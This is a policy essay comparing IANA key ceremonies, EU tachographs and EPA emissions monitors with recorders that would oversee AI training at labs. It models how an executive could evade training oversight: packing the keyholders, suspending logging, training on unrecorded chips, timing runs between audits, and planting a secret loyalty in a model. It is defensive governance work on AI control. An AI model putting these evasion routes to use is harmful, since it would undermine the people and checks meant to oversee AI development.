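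### Which powers to share

Shared custody suits rare decisions, especially ones where nothing bad happens if the holders fail to meet.

| Decision | What three signatures would allow | If the holders can't meet |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Turning off or reconfiguring the recorder | Logging continues |
| Approved code | Adding a new version of the recorder or firmware to the approved list | The lab keeps using the old version |
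| Hardware rule | Installing firmware that changes the rule | The old rule stays until it expires |
| Everyday training | Starting a job | Training stops |

The last row is a bad use of keyholders because a lab may start thousands of jobs a week, and IANA schedules four and a half hours for one ceremony. IANA's ceremonies can take that long because the root key only has to sign other keys once a quarter. A lab's keyholders could similarly authorize an automatic recorder for three months and let it admit the jobs.

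Keyholders also have to know what they are approving. They receive a new firmware version as a hash, which doesn't show what changed, so a chief executive could falsely describe it as a bug fix. IANA publishes its signing computer's operating system and the hash of that software, so outsiders can examine it. A lab's keyholders would need the same access to the firmware, and probably their own engineer to read the changes and confirm that the revised code produces the hash they were given.

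### The arithmetic of three out of five

Suppose a lab has five keyholders, and each has an independent 10% chance of being corruptible, meaning willing to approve an improper change. A corrupt quorum exists if three, four or all five are:

(10 × 0.1³ × 0.9²) + (5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9) + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three and four people out of five. If each holder is also reachable 90% of the time, at least three are reachable about 99.1% of the time, by the same formula with 0.9 and 0.1 swapped.

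| Signatures needed | Chance of a corrupt quorum | Chance that a quorum is reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 99.95% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 91.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 59.0% |
| 3 of 7 | 2.6% | 99.98% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.02% | 97.4% |

The last two rows are IANA's rules. IANA keeps routine signing easy to arrange because a missed ceremony could disrupt the internet. It requires more people to recover the backups, which it may never need to do.

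Even cryptographers can get this balance wrong. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) split the key to its 2025 election among three trustees and required all three shares to decrypt the result. One trustee lost a share, and the association had to annul the election, according to Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. heise online's *WTF* suggests the association had worried more about collusion than about locking itself out. On the assumptions above, requiring all three shares carries a 0.1% chance of corruption, but the key is available only 72.9% of the time. The association is switching to two out of three, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025). That would raise the chance of corruption to 2.8% and availability to 97.2%.

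All of these numbers assume that the holders are independent. In 2020, one virus made most of IANA's officers unreachable at the same time.

### When the executive picks the keyholders

An executive who employs some of the holders can make the calculated odds more wrong than a virus can. Suppose a corrupt chief executive wants three of five signatures, employees always obey, and each outsider has a 10% chance of agreeing.

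| Employees among the five holders | Chance of getting three signatures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 5.2% |
| 2 | 27.1% |
| 3 | 100% |

Even as a minority, two employees make the executive about 30 times as likely to succeed. An outsider who consults for the lab or owns its shares may behave more like an employee than is assumed in the table.

Shared custody depends as much on who controls the machines as on who the keyholders are. Multichain, a cryptocurrency service, divided its keys among several servers so that no single server could move customers' money. It later admitted that all the servers ran under its chief executive's personal cloud account, according to Blockworks' *Multichain*. The threshold scheme therefore had only one real keyholder, and after Chinese police detained the chief executive in May 2023 and seized devices, the rest of the team couldn't get into the servers.

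Appointments can produce the same result slowly. If five holders serve staggered five-year terms and the chief executive fills each vacancy, the executive will have chosen a majority after three years. IANA's volunteers apply for vacancies, and IANA's staff keep the list of holders and arrange handovers. Seventeen of the 21 seats have changed hands since 2010, so the people who run that process have had many chances to influence who holds the keys. At a lab, the remaining holders could choose each replacement from candidates nominated by outside institutions. The lab could object to a conflict of interest, but it shouldn't be able to dismiss holders or set their pay.

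### Lost shares and former holders

IANA checks every year that each of the seven recovery volunteers still has their share. The volunteers can recover the protecting key as long as no more than two shares are lost. If a third were lost, IANA could still issue new shares while a working module held the key.

Replacing a holder takes more than handing their share to someone new, because the old holder may have kept a copy. The usual solution is to give every current holder a new share of the same secret. In the earlier example, a dealer could change the slope from 3 to 7, which gives new shares of 12, 2 and 9. A former holder's old share of 8 would then not work with holder 2's new share of 2, because together they give 14 instead of the secret, 5. But two former holders with old shares of 8 and 11 could still recover the secret, so the lab would have to either change the key itself or make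 sure they had destroyed their shares.

Changing the root key takes years because computers all over the world must first be set to trust the new one. IANA generated the latest replacement in 2024 and scheduled its first use for October 11, 2026, according to a timeline from NOG.FI. A lab that used separate signatures would only have to remove one person's key from the list on its own machines, with three other holders' approval.

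### Emergencies and governments

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) still allows staff to drill open the officers' boxes on camera if the officers can't come and the signatures are about to expire. If neither site is usable, staff can create a temporary root key elsewhere.

A lab will have emergencies too, such as a security flaw in the recorder that it must fix overnight. If its chief executive can declare an emergency and suspend logging for 72 hours, the lab could complete 54 consecutive 80-minute training runs without logging them. The emergency procedure should therefore let staff stop training without involving the keyholders, but it should never allow training while the recorder is off.

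Governments can also pressure keyholders. George Michaelson, one of IANA's officers, pointed out in *A response to “Second IANA Naming Function Review Team (IFR2) Initial Report”* (Michaelson, 2025) that both ceremony sites are in the United States, and that visa restrictions could keep a quorum away. Michaelson asked ICANN to consider a site abroad, suggesting Geneva or Singapore. The review team ruled the question out of scope and passed it to ICANN's board, according to ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review Final Report* (2025).

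If any three of five key holders could approve a change, a lab could allow at most two holders from any one country. A government that controlled both would be one signature short of forcing a change through, and it couldn't block one because the other three could approve it. It could still give orders to the lab or seize the machines.

### Systems that run without the key

The root key is powerful because its signatures expire. Without the April 2020 ceremony, security checks on internet names would have started failing that July (Domain Incite, 2020). ICANN's board warned of a "high risk of widespread outages" (Murphy, 2020, *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says*). The IACR's election also depended on its keyholders, since nobody could read the result without all three shares.

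Ordinary AI chips can train a model without anyone's signature. Even if five honest people held the keys needed to turn off a lab's recorder, an executive could run the job on 32 chips that never had a recorder. The keys matter only if they unlock something the executive needs, such as encrypted weights or access to servers that reject unlogged models.

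## Tachographs and smokestack monitors: recorders imposed on their operators

A lab that owns its chips can leave the recorder off some of them. Trucking and power companies also own their machines, but governments require them to install recorders and can punish them for running without one. In Europe, tachographs record how long truck drivers have been at the wheel. In the United States, power plants have to measure the gases in their smokestacks. Both systems have lasted for decades, although neither has eliminated cheating.

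### A sealed sensor on the gearbox

EU law limits drivers of heavy trucks and buses to 56 hours of driving a week and 90 hours in any two weeks, according to the European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024). They must also take a 45-minute break after at most four and a half hours of driving. Companies have a financial reason to ignore these limits. Staff make up 30% to 40% of operating costs, according to the European Commission's *Measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph system* (2011), so a company whose drivers skip their rest can undercut a competitor that follows the rules.

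In a digital tachograph, a motion sensor on the gearbox sends a signal to a recording unit in the cab. An approved workshop seals the connection to the gearbox, so nobody can remove the sensor without breaking the seal. The workshop also pairs the two devices by having them exchange secret keys, after which the recording unit accepts only encrypted messages from that sensor.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014) lets a garage break a tachograph seal when a repair requires it. A written statement giving the time and the reason must then stay in the vehicle, and an approved workshop must replace the seal within seven days. A data center would need a similar procedure, because technicians regularly replace faulty parts.

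Encryption protects the signal only after the sensor has measured the movement. Smart tachographs, required in new vehicles since June 2019, therefore compare the sensor's readings with satellite data. A second version, required since August 2023, can also check that the satellite signal is genuine. But the European service needed for this check wasn't ready in time, so the first units shipped without the check and had to be upgraded later at a workshop, according to CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS Consultants' *TRACE 2 Enforcement Guidance Document on Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2023).

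A manufacturer can't sell a tachograph until a national authority has approved the model, and approval requires a security certificate from a separate body. The manufacturer also has to notify the authority before changing the hardware or software. The truck company has no say in these decisions. If a similar rule covered training recorders, a lab's executives couldn't order a version that records less.

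### Four cards for four jobs

National authorities issue four kinds of smart card, each of which gives its holder different powers over the tachograph.

| Card | Who holds it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | One named driver | Identifies the driver and stores a record of their work |
| Company | The transport company | Reads and downloads the company's own data |
| Workshop | Staff of an approved workshop | Activates, tests and calibrates the tachograph |
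| Control | Police and inspectors | Reads the data in tachographs and on driver cards |

A truck's owner can read the tachograph's record but can't recalibrate the tachograph. A lab's training recorder could work the same way, with executives able to read the log but only an outside technician able to change the recorder's settings.

Workshop cards expire after a year at most. Driver cards last up to five years, and before issuing one, a country has to check electronically that the driver doesn't already have another. In 2011, police and inspection bodies told the European Commission informally that misuse of driver cards accounted for around 40% of tachograph fraud. A card identifies its official holder, who may not be the person driving. A lab approver's signing key has the same weakness, since a valid signature doesn't prove who used the key.

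### Workshops that the truck's owner pays

An approved workshop has to inspect each tachograph at least every two years, checking the seals and settings and looking for signs of manipulation. Governments audit every workshop's procedures at least every two years and make unannounced technical checks on at least 10% of workshops each year. They can withdraw a workshop's approval, in which case it also loses its cards.

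The truck's owner normally pays the workshop, so the workshop has some of the same reasons to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat. The European Parliament and Council require governments to prevent conflicts of interest but largely let them decide how. When countries chose workshops for digital tachographs, they tried to exclude those with a history of fraud. The European Commission put these at around 30% of the older network.

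An AI lab would probably have fewer technicians to choose from. A government can close a bad tachograph workshop because others are nearby, but only one or two firms might know how to service a training recorder. Withdrawing a firm's license could leave the recorder without maintenance, so a custodian might keep using a technician it no longer trusted.

### Reading the recorder from the roadside

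Smart tachographs can send a short report by radio to a police reader while the truck is moving. The first version transmits 19 items, including any recent power interruptions, the time of the latest attempted security breach, and the dates of the last two calibrations. The second version adds six more, mostly about driving time.

Officers use the report to decide which trucks to stop. It can't trigger an automatic fine, and officers have to delete the data within three hours unless the data suggests manipulation or misuse. EU countries were supposed to have enough readers by August 2024, but some didn't, according to trans.info's *EU-wide remote tachograph implementation delayed in some countries*.

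This kind of limited report could suit a lab that wants to protect its secrets. The lab's recorder could report to a custodian every few minutes whether it had lost power, whether anyone had changed its settings and when a technician last tested it, without sending anything about the model or data. The custodian could ask for the full record if something looked wrong.

A truck can keep working with a broken tachograph if the driver writes down the hours by hand. The company has to get the device repaired as soon as circumstances permit, on the road if the truck can't return to base within a week. If the company doesn't, the authorities can ban the truck from use. A lab shouldn't get a week, because a small training run needs far less time.

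### How often drivers and companies cheat

According to the European Commission, manipulation and misuse of tachographs made up 6% of the offenses officers found at the roadside in 2021 and 2022, up from 4% in the previous two years. Its *Implementation in 2021-2022 of Regulation (EC) No 561/2006* (2024) puts the total at about 1.53 million roadside offenses, so the 6% comes to roughly 92,000. Officers checked 3.56 million vehicles and so found about 2.6 of these offenses for every 100 vehicles.

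National authorities send these figures to the European Commission every two years on a standard form. The figures cover only the trucks that officers stopped. They may overstate cheating if officers prefer to stop suspicious-looking trucks, but they also omit manipulation that is hard to see at the roadside. In its 2011 assessment, the Commission calculated that tachographs were misused or manipulated in about 3% of checked trucks, then assumed a rate of 2% for the whole fleet. British authorities had informally reported finding such abuse in 10% to 20% of their checks.

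Some national figures are hard to trust. In Malta, manipulation and misuse made up 39% of roadside offenses, but Malta had one inspector and reported stopping 22 vehicles. Inspectors found 0.08 offenses of all types per 100 working days checked in Latvia and 12.4 in Cyprus, a gap that probably reflects differences between the inspectors as much as between the drivers. Between the two reporting periods, the number of officers trained to analyze digital tachographs fell from 20,058 to 17,081, and the number of analysis devices they had fell from about 13,000 to 8,336.

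Even so, limited checking can deter a trucking company, because it has to cheat repeatedly to make much money. Inspectors check 4.7% of working days. If they checked at random and always recognized a violation, they would catch someone who cheated for 50 days about 91% of the time (1 − 0.953⁵⁰). Someone who cheated for only one day would have a 95% chance of escaping, and one day may be all an executive needs to plant a secret loyalty in an AI model.

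### Smokestack monitors that have to prove their accuracy

Part 75 of the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) rules requires coal-fired power plants to measure their sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxide emissions continuously. Instruments in the smokestack measure the concentration of each gas and how fast the exhaust flows, and a computer calculates hourly emissions from these readings.

The plant owns the instruments, so it has to show regularly that they are accurate. Each day the plant operates, it tests them with gases of known concentration. If a pollutant monitor is off by more than about 5% of its measuring range, its readings are generally invalid until the plant fixes it.

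Once or twice a year, testers also measure the same exhaust at the same time with a separate set of instruments. They make at least nine comparisons, and the plant's monitor generally has to agree with their instruments to within 10%. The plant sends its hourly data to the EPA electronically every quarter, with a statement from a named representative that the data is accurate.

Like the daily gas test for smokestack monitors, a small, harmless job with known code, data and random seed could expose a faulty training recorder before anyone needed its evidence. If the software gives exactly repeatable results, the custodian running the job would know in advance which hashes the recorder should report.

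### What a silent monitor costs

A plant operator who could switch off a monitor without penalty would be tempted to do so whenever emissions were high. Part 75 therefore fills each hour of missing data with an estimate, which becomes less favorable to the plant as the gap gets longer or the monitor's record gets worse. *Missing Data Substitution Procedures*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), gives the method for sulfur dioxide.

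Suppose a plant emits one ton an hour when its concentration monitor reads 100 parts per million (ppm). That monitor then fails for 48 hours, while the flow monitor keeps working. In the previous 720 hours of good data, 90% of readings were at or below 140 ppm, 95% were at or below 160 ppm, and the highest was 220 ppm. The highest concentration the plant could produce is 1,000 ppm.

| Share of operating hours with good data | Value used for the 48-hour gap | Emissions charged to the plant |
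|---|---|---|
| At least 95% | 140 ppm | 67 tons |
| 90% to 95% | 160 ppm | 77 tons |
| 80% to 90% | 220 ppm | 106 tons |
| Below 80% | 1,000 ppm | 480 tons |

If the plant kept running normally, its true emissions were 48 tons. The rules are lenient about short faults. A plant in the top row can fill a gap of up to 24 hours with the average of the readings just before and after it, and a plant in the second row can do the same for up to eight hours. A plant can also avoid gaps by installing a certified backup monitor.

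Plants need one tradable permit, called an allowance, for each ton of sulfur dioxide. In the last row, the plant has to use 432 more allowances than it would have with a working monitor. In late 2005, when an allowance cost more than $1,000, the extra allowances would have cost over $432,000. In recent years allowances have sold at EPA auctions for less than a dollar, so the same number would cost less than $432. The formula hasn't changed, but it now gives plants hardly any financial reason to keep this monitor running. A plant could still face enforcement for breaking the monitoring rules.

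### Chinese power plants seen from space

Chinese coal plants also have monitors in their smokestacks, and in July 2014 many of the plants had to meet tighter limits on sulfur dioxide. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying Coal Power Plant Responses to Tighter SO₂ Emissions Standards in China*, found that the concentrations the monitors reported fell by an average of 13.9% after the deadline. They compared these reports with NASA satellite measurements of the air above the plants.

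The monitor and satellite data agreed fairly well where the new limits were less strict. In the regions with the toughest limits, plants reported large reductions that the satellite data didn't confirm. This suggests that some plants falsified their data where the limits were hardest to meet. But the satellite data couldn't prove that any particular plant had done so, because the satellite measures all the sulfur dioxide over an area and its readings are noisy.

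### Pollution on the days without a measurement

The timing of measurements also matters. Many official monitors of outdoor air in the United States have measured fine particles only once every six days, on a schedule that the EPA publishes in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare monitored and unmonitored days and found about 1.6% more particle pollution on unmonitored days. The difference was greatest when an area was at high risk of breaking federal limits. Local governments also issued more air-quality warnings on the days when the monitors were running.

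A difference of 1.6% is small, and these monitors measured a whole area's air, which no single polluter controls. A lab's chief executive has far more control over what the lab does on a given day. If auditors announced their visits, the executive could schedule a secret training run for another week, so a training recorder needs to operate continuously.

### Volkswagen on the road

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official US laboratory emissions tests because their software reduced emissions during the tests. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported measurements from three diesel cars that they had fitted with portable instruments and driven on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

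Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year after road tests produced evidence of its deception. It admitted the deception in September 2015 because the EPA and California's regulator had made clear that they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models for sale without an adequate explanation.

The West Virginia researchers didn't need Volkswagen's permission, because anyone can drive a car on a public road. A satellite can measure a plant's gas after it leaves the chimney. But a training run leaves almost no trace outside the data center, so a second measurement usually requires equipment on the lab's premises, such as a probe that measures a chip's current. A lab that runs its own site could refuse to let anyone install it.

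### What a training recorder could have in 2026

Tachographs and smokestack monitors work as well as they do because several protections support one another. Some of these protections could already be applied to AI training if a lab agreed.

| Protection | Tachograph | US smokestack monitor | Training recorder in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard equipment | Approved models only | Monitors certified to federal standards | Prototypes, with no common standard |
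| Outside servicing | Approved workshops | Reference tests, often by outside firms | Possible by contract, but nobody licenses the technicians |
| Penalty for gaps | Fines, and possibly a ban on using the truck | Higher estimated emissions | Possible by contract |
| Independent second measurement | Satellite data | Reference tests | Provider's usage and power records, if an outsider runs the site |
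| Power to stop the activity | Police and inspectors | EPA, through the courts | Provider, if its contract allows |

The biggest technical gap is the lack of standard equipment, since nobody has publicly shown a training recorder that works across a whole lab and every type of chip it uses. For now, a cloud provider's usage records could serve as a cruder recorder.

The biggest legal gap is in the power to stop training. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand that a company restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market. That threat might deter a lab, much as the threat to Volkswagen's 2016 models worked on Volkswagen. But the Commission could act only on a breach of the Act, and an executive who bypassed the lab's own approval rule might not have breached it.

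### A missing-data rule for training

A contract could adopt the principle behind Part 75 without waiting for new hardware or laws. If the records for 32 chips went blank for 80 minutes, the custodian would assume the lab had used those chips to train on unapproved data. Any weights that had been on them, and any later weights derived from those, would lose their approval. To regain approval, the lab would have to return to a checkpoint from before the gap or let an auditor replay the work done since.

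If a 40,000-chip run had to repeat 12 hours of work, it would use another 480,000 chip-hours, which would cost $1.44 million at $3 per chip-hour. That cost would give the lab's engineers a strong reason to keep the recorder working and to object if an executive told them to turn it off.

The custodian would still need to forgive honest faults. The EPA does this partly based on how long the gap lasts, but a small training run would fit easily into its 24-hour allowance. The custodian should instead forgive a gap only if separate power readings showed that the chips were idle. Under Part 75, the estimate used to fill a gap can also be too low if a plant pollutes unusually heavily while its monitor is down. A lab's custodian should expect a similar problem with its own estimates, because an executive would create a gap to do something unusual.

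The penalty falls on the lab, so it may not deter an executive. Someone who wanted an altered copy of the model could make it during the gap and let the company pay to repeat the official run. The lab's servers would still have to refuse to run any model without a complete record.

### Tons of gas and improper objectives

The EPA can charge a plant for each ton of sulfur dioxide because a ton counts the same regardless of which plant emits it or why. Training violations have no comparable unit. Regulators can also fill gaps in emissions data with a pessimistic estimate, which would not work for a missing record of a training run's objective.

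The tachograph is a better comparison here. The main danger on the road is a tired driver, but a tachograph can't measure tiredness. Lawmakers instead limited driving hours, which a machine can count and a court can understand. A training-integrity rule can do the same by requiring the lab to log the dataset and have two authorized people approve it before the run. A recorder can help check whether the lab did both, without anyone having to define an improper objective.

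However, approval is a weaker indicator of good intentions than driving hours are of fatigue. Long hours tire almost everyone, including drivers who are trying to deceive the police. But if an executive gets a harmful dataset approved, the record will correctly show that the lab followed the rule.

Regulators also have far more trucks than AI labs to learn from. Around six million vehicles had tachographs at the end of 2010, so manufacturers could spread the cost of developing the devices, and inspectors saw violations every day. Only a handful of labs train the most capable models, and an inspector might go a career without seeing a real case of a secret loyalty.

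Police can stop one truck without much disruption because there are so many others. *Manipulating Tachographs On the Rise*, from the traffic police network ROADPOL, reports that in one week of checks during the pandemic, European officers barred 1,889 trucks and buses from continuing until someone fixed the vehicle or its load. Each order probably meant a late delivery or some annoyed passengers. Halting a frontier lab would be far more disruptive, so a regulator would hesitate to do it over a blank record, and the lab's executives would know that.
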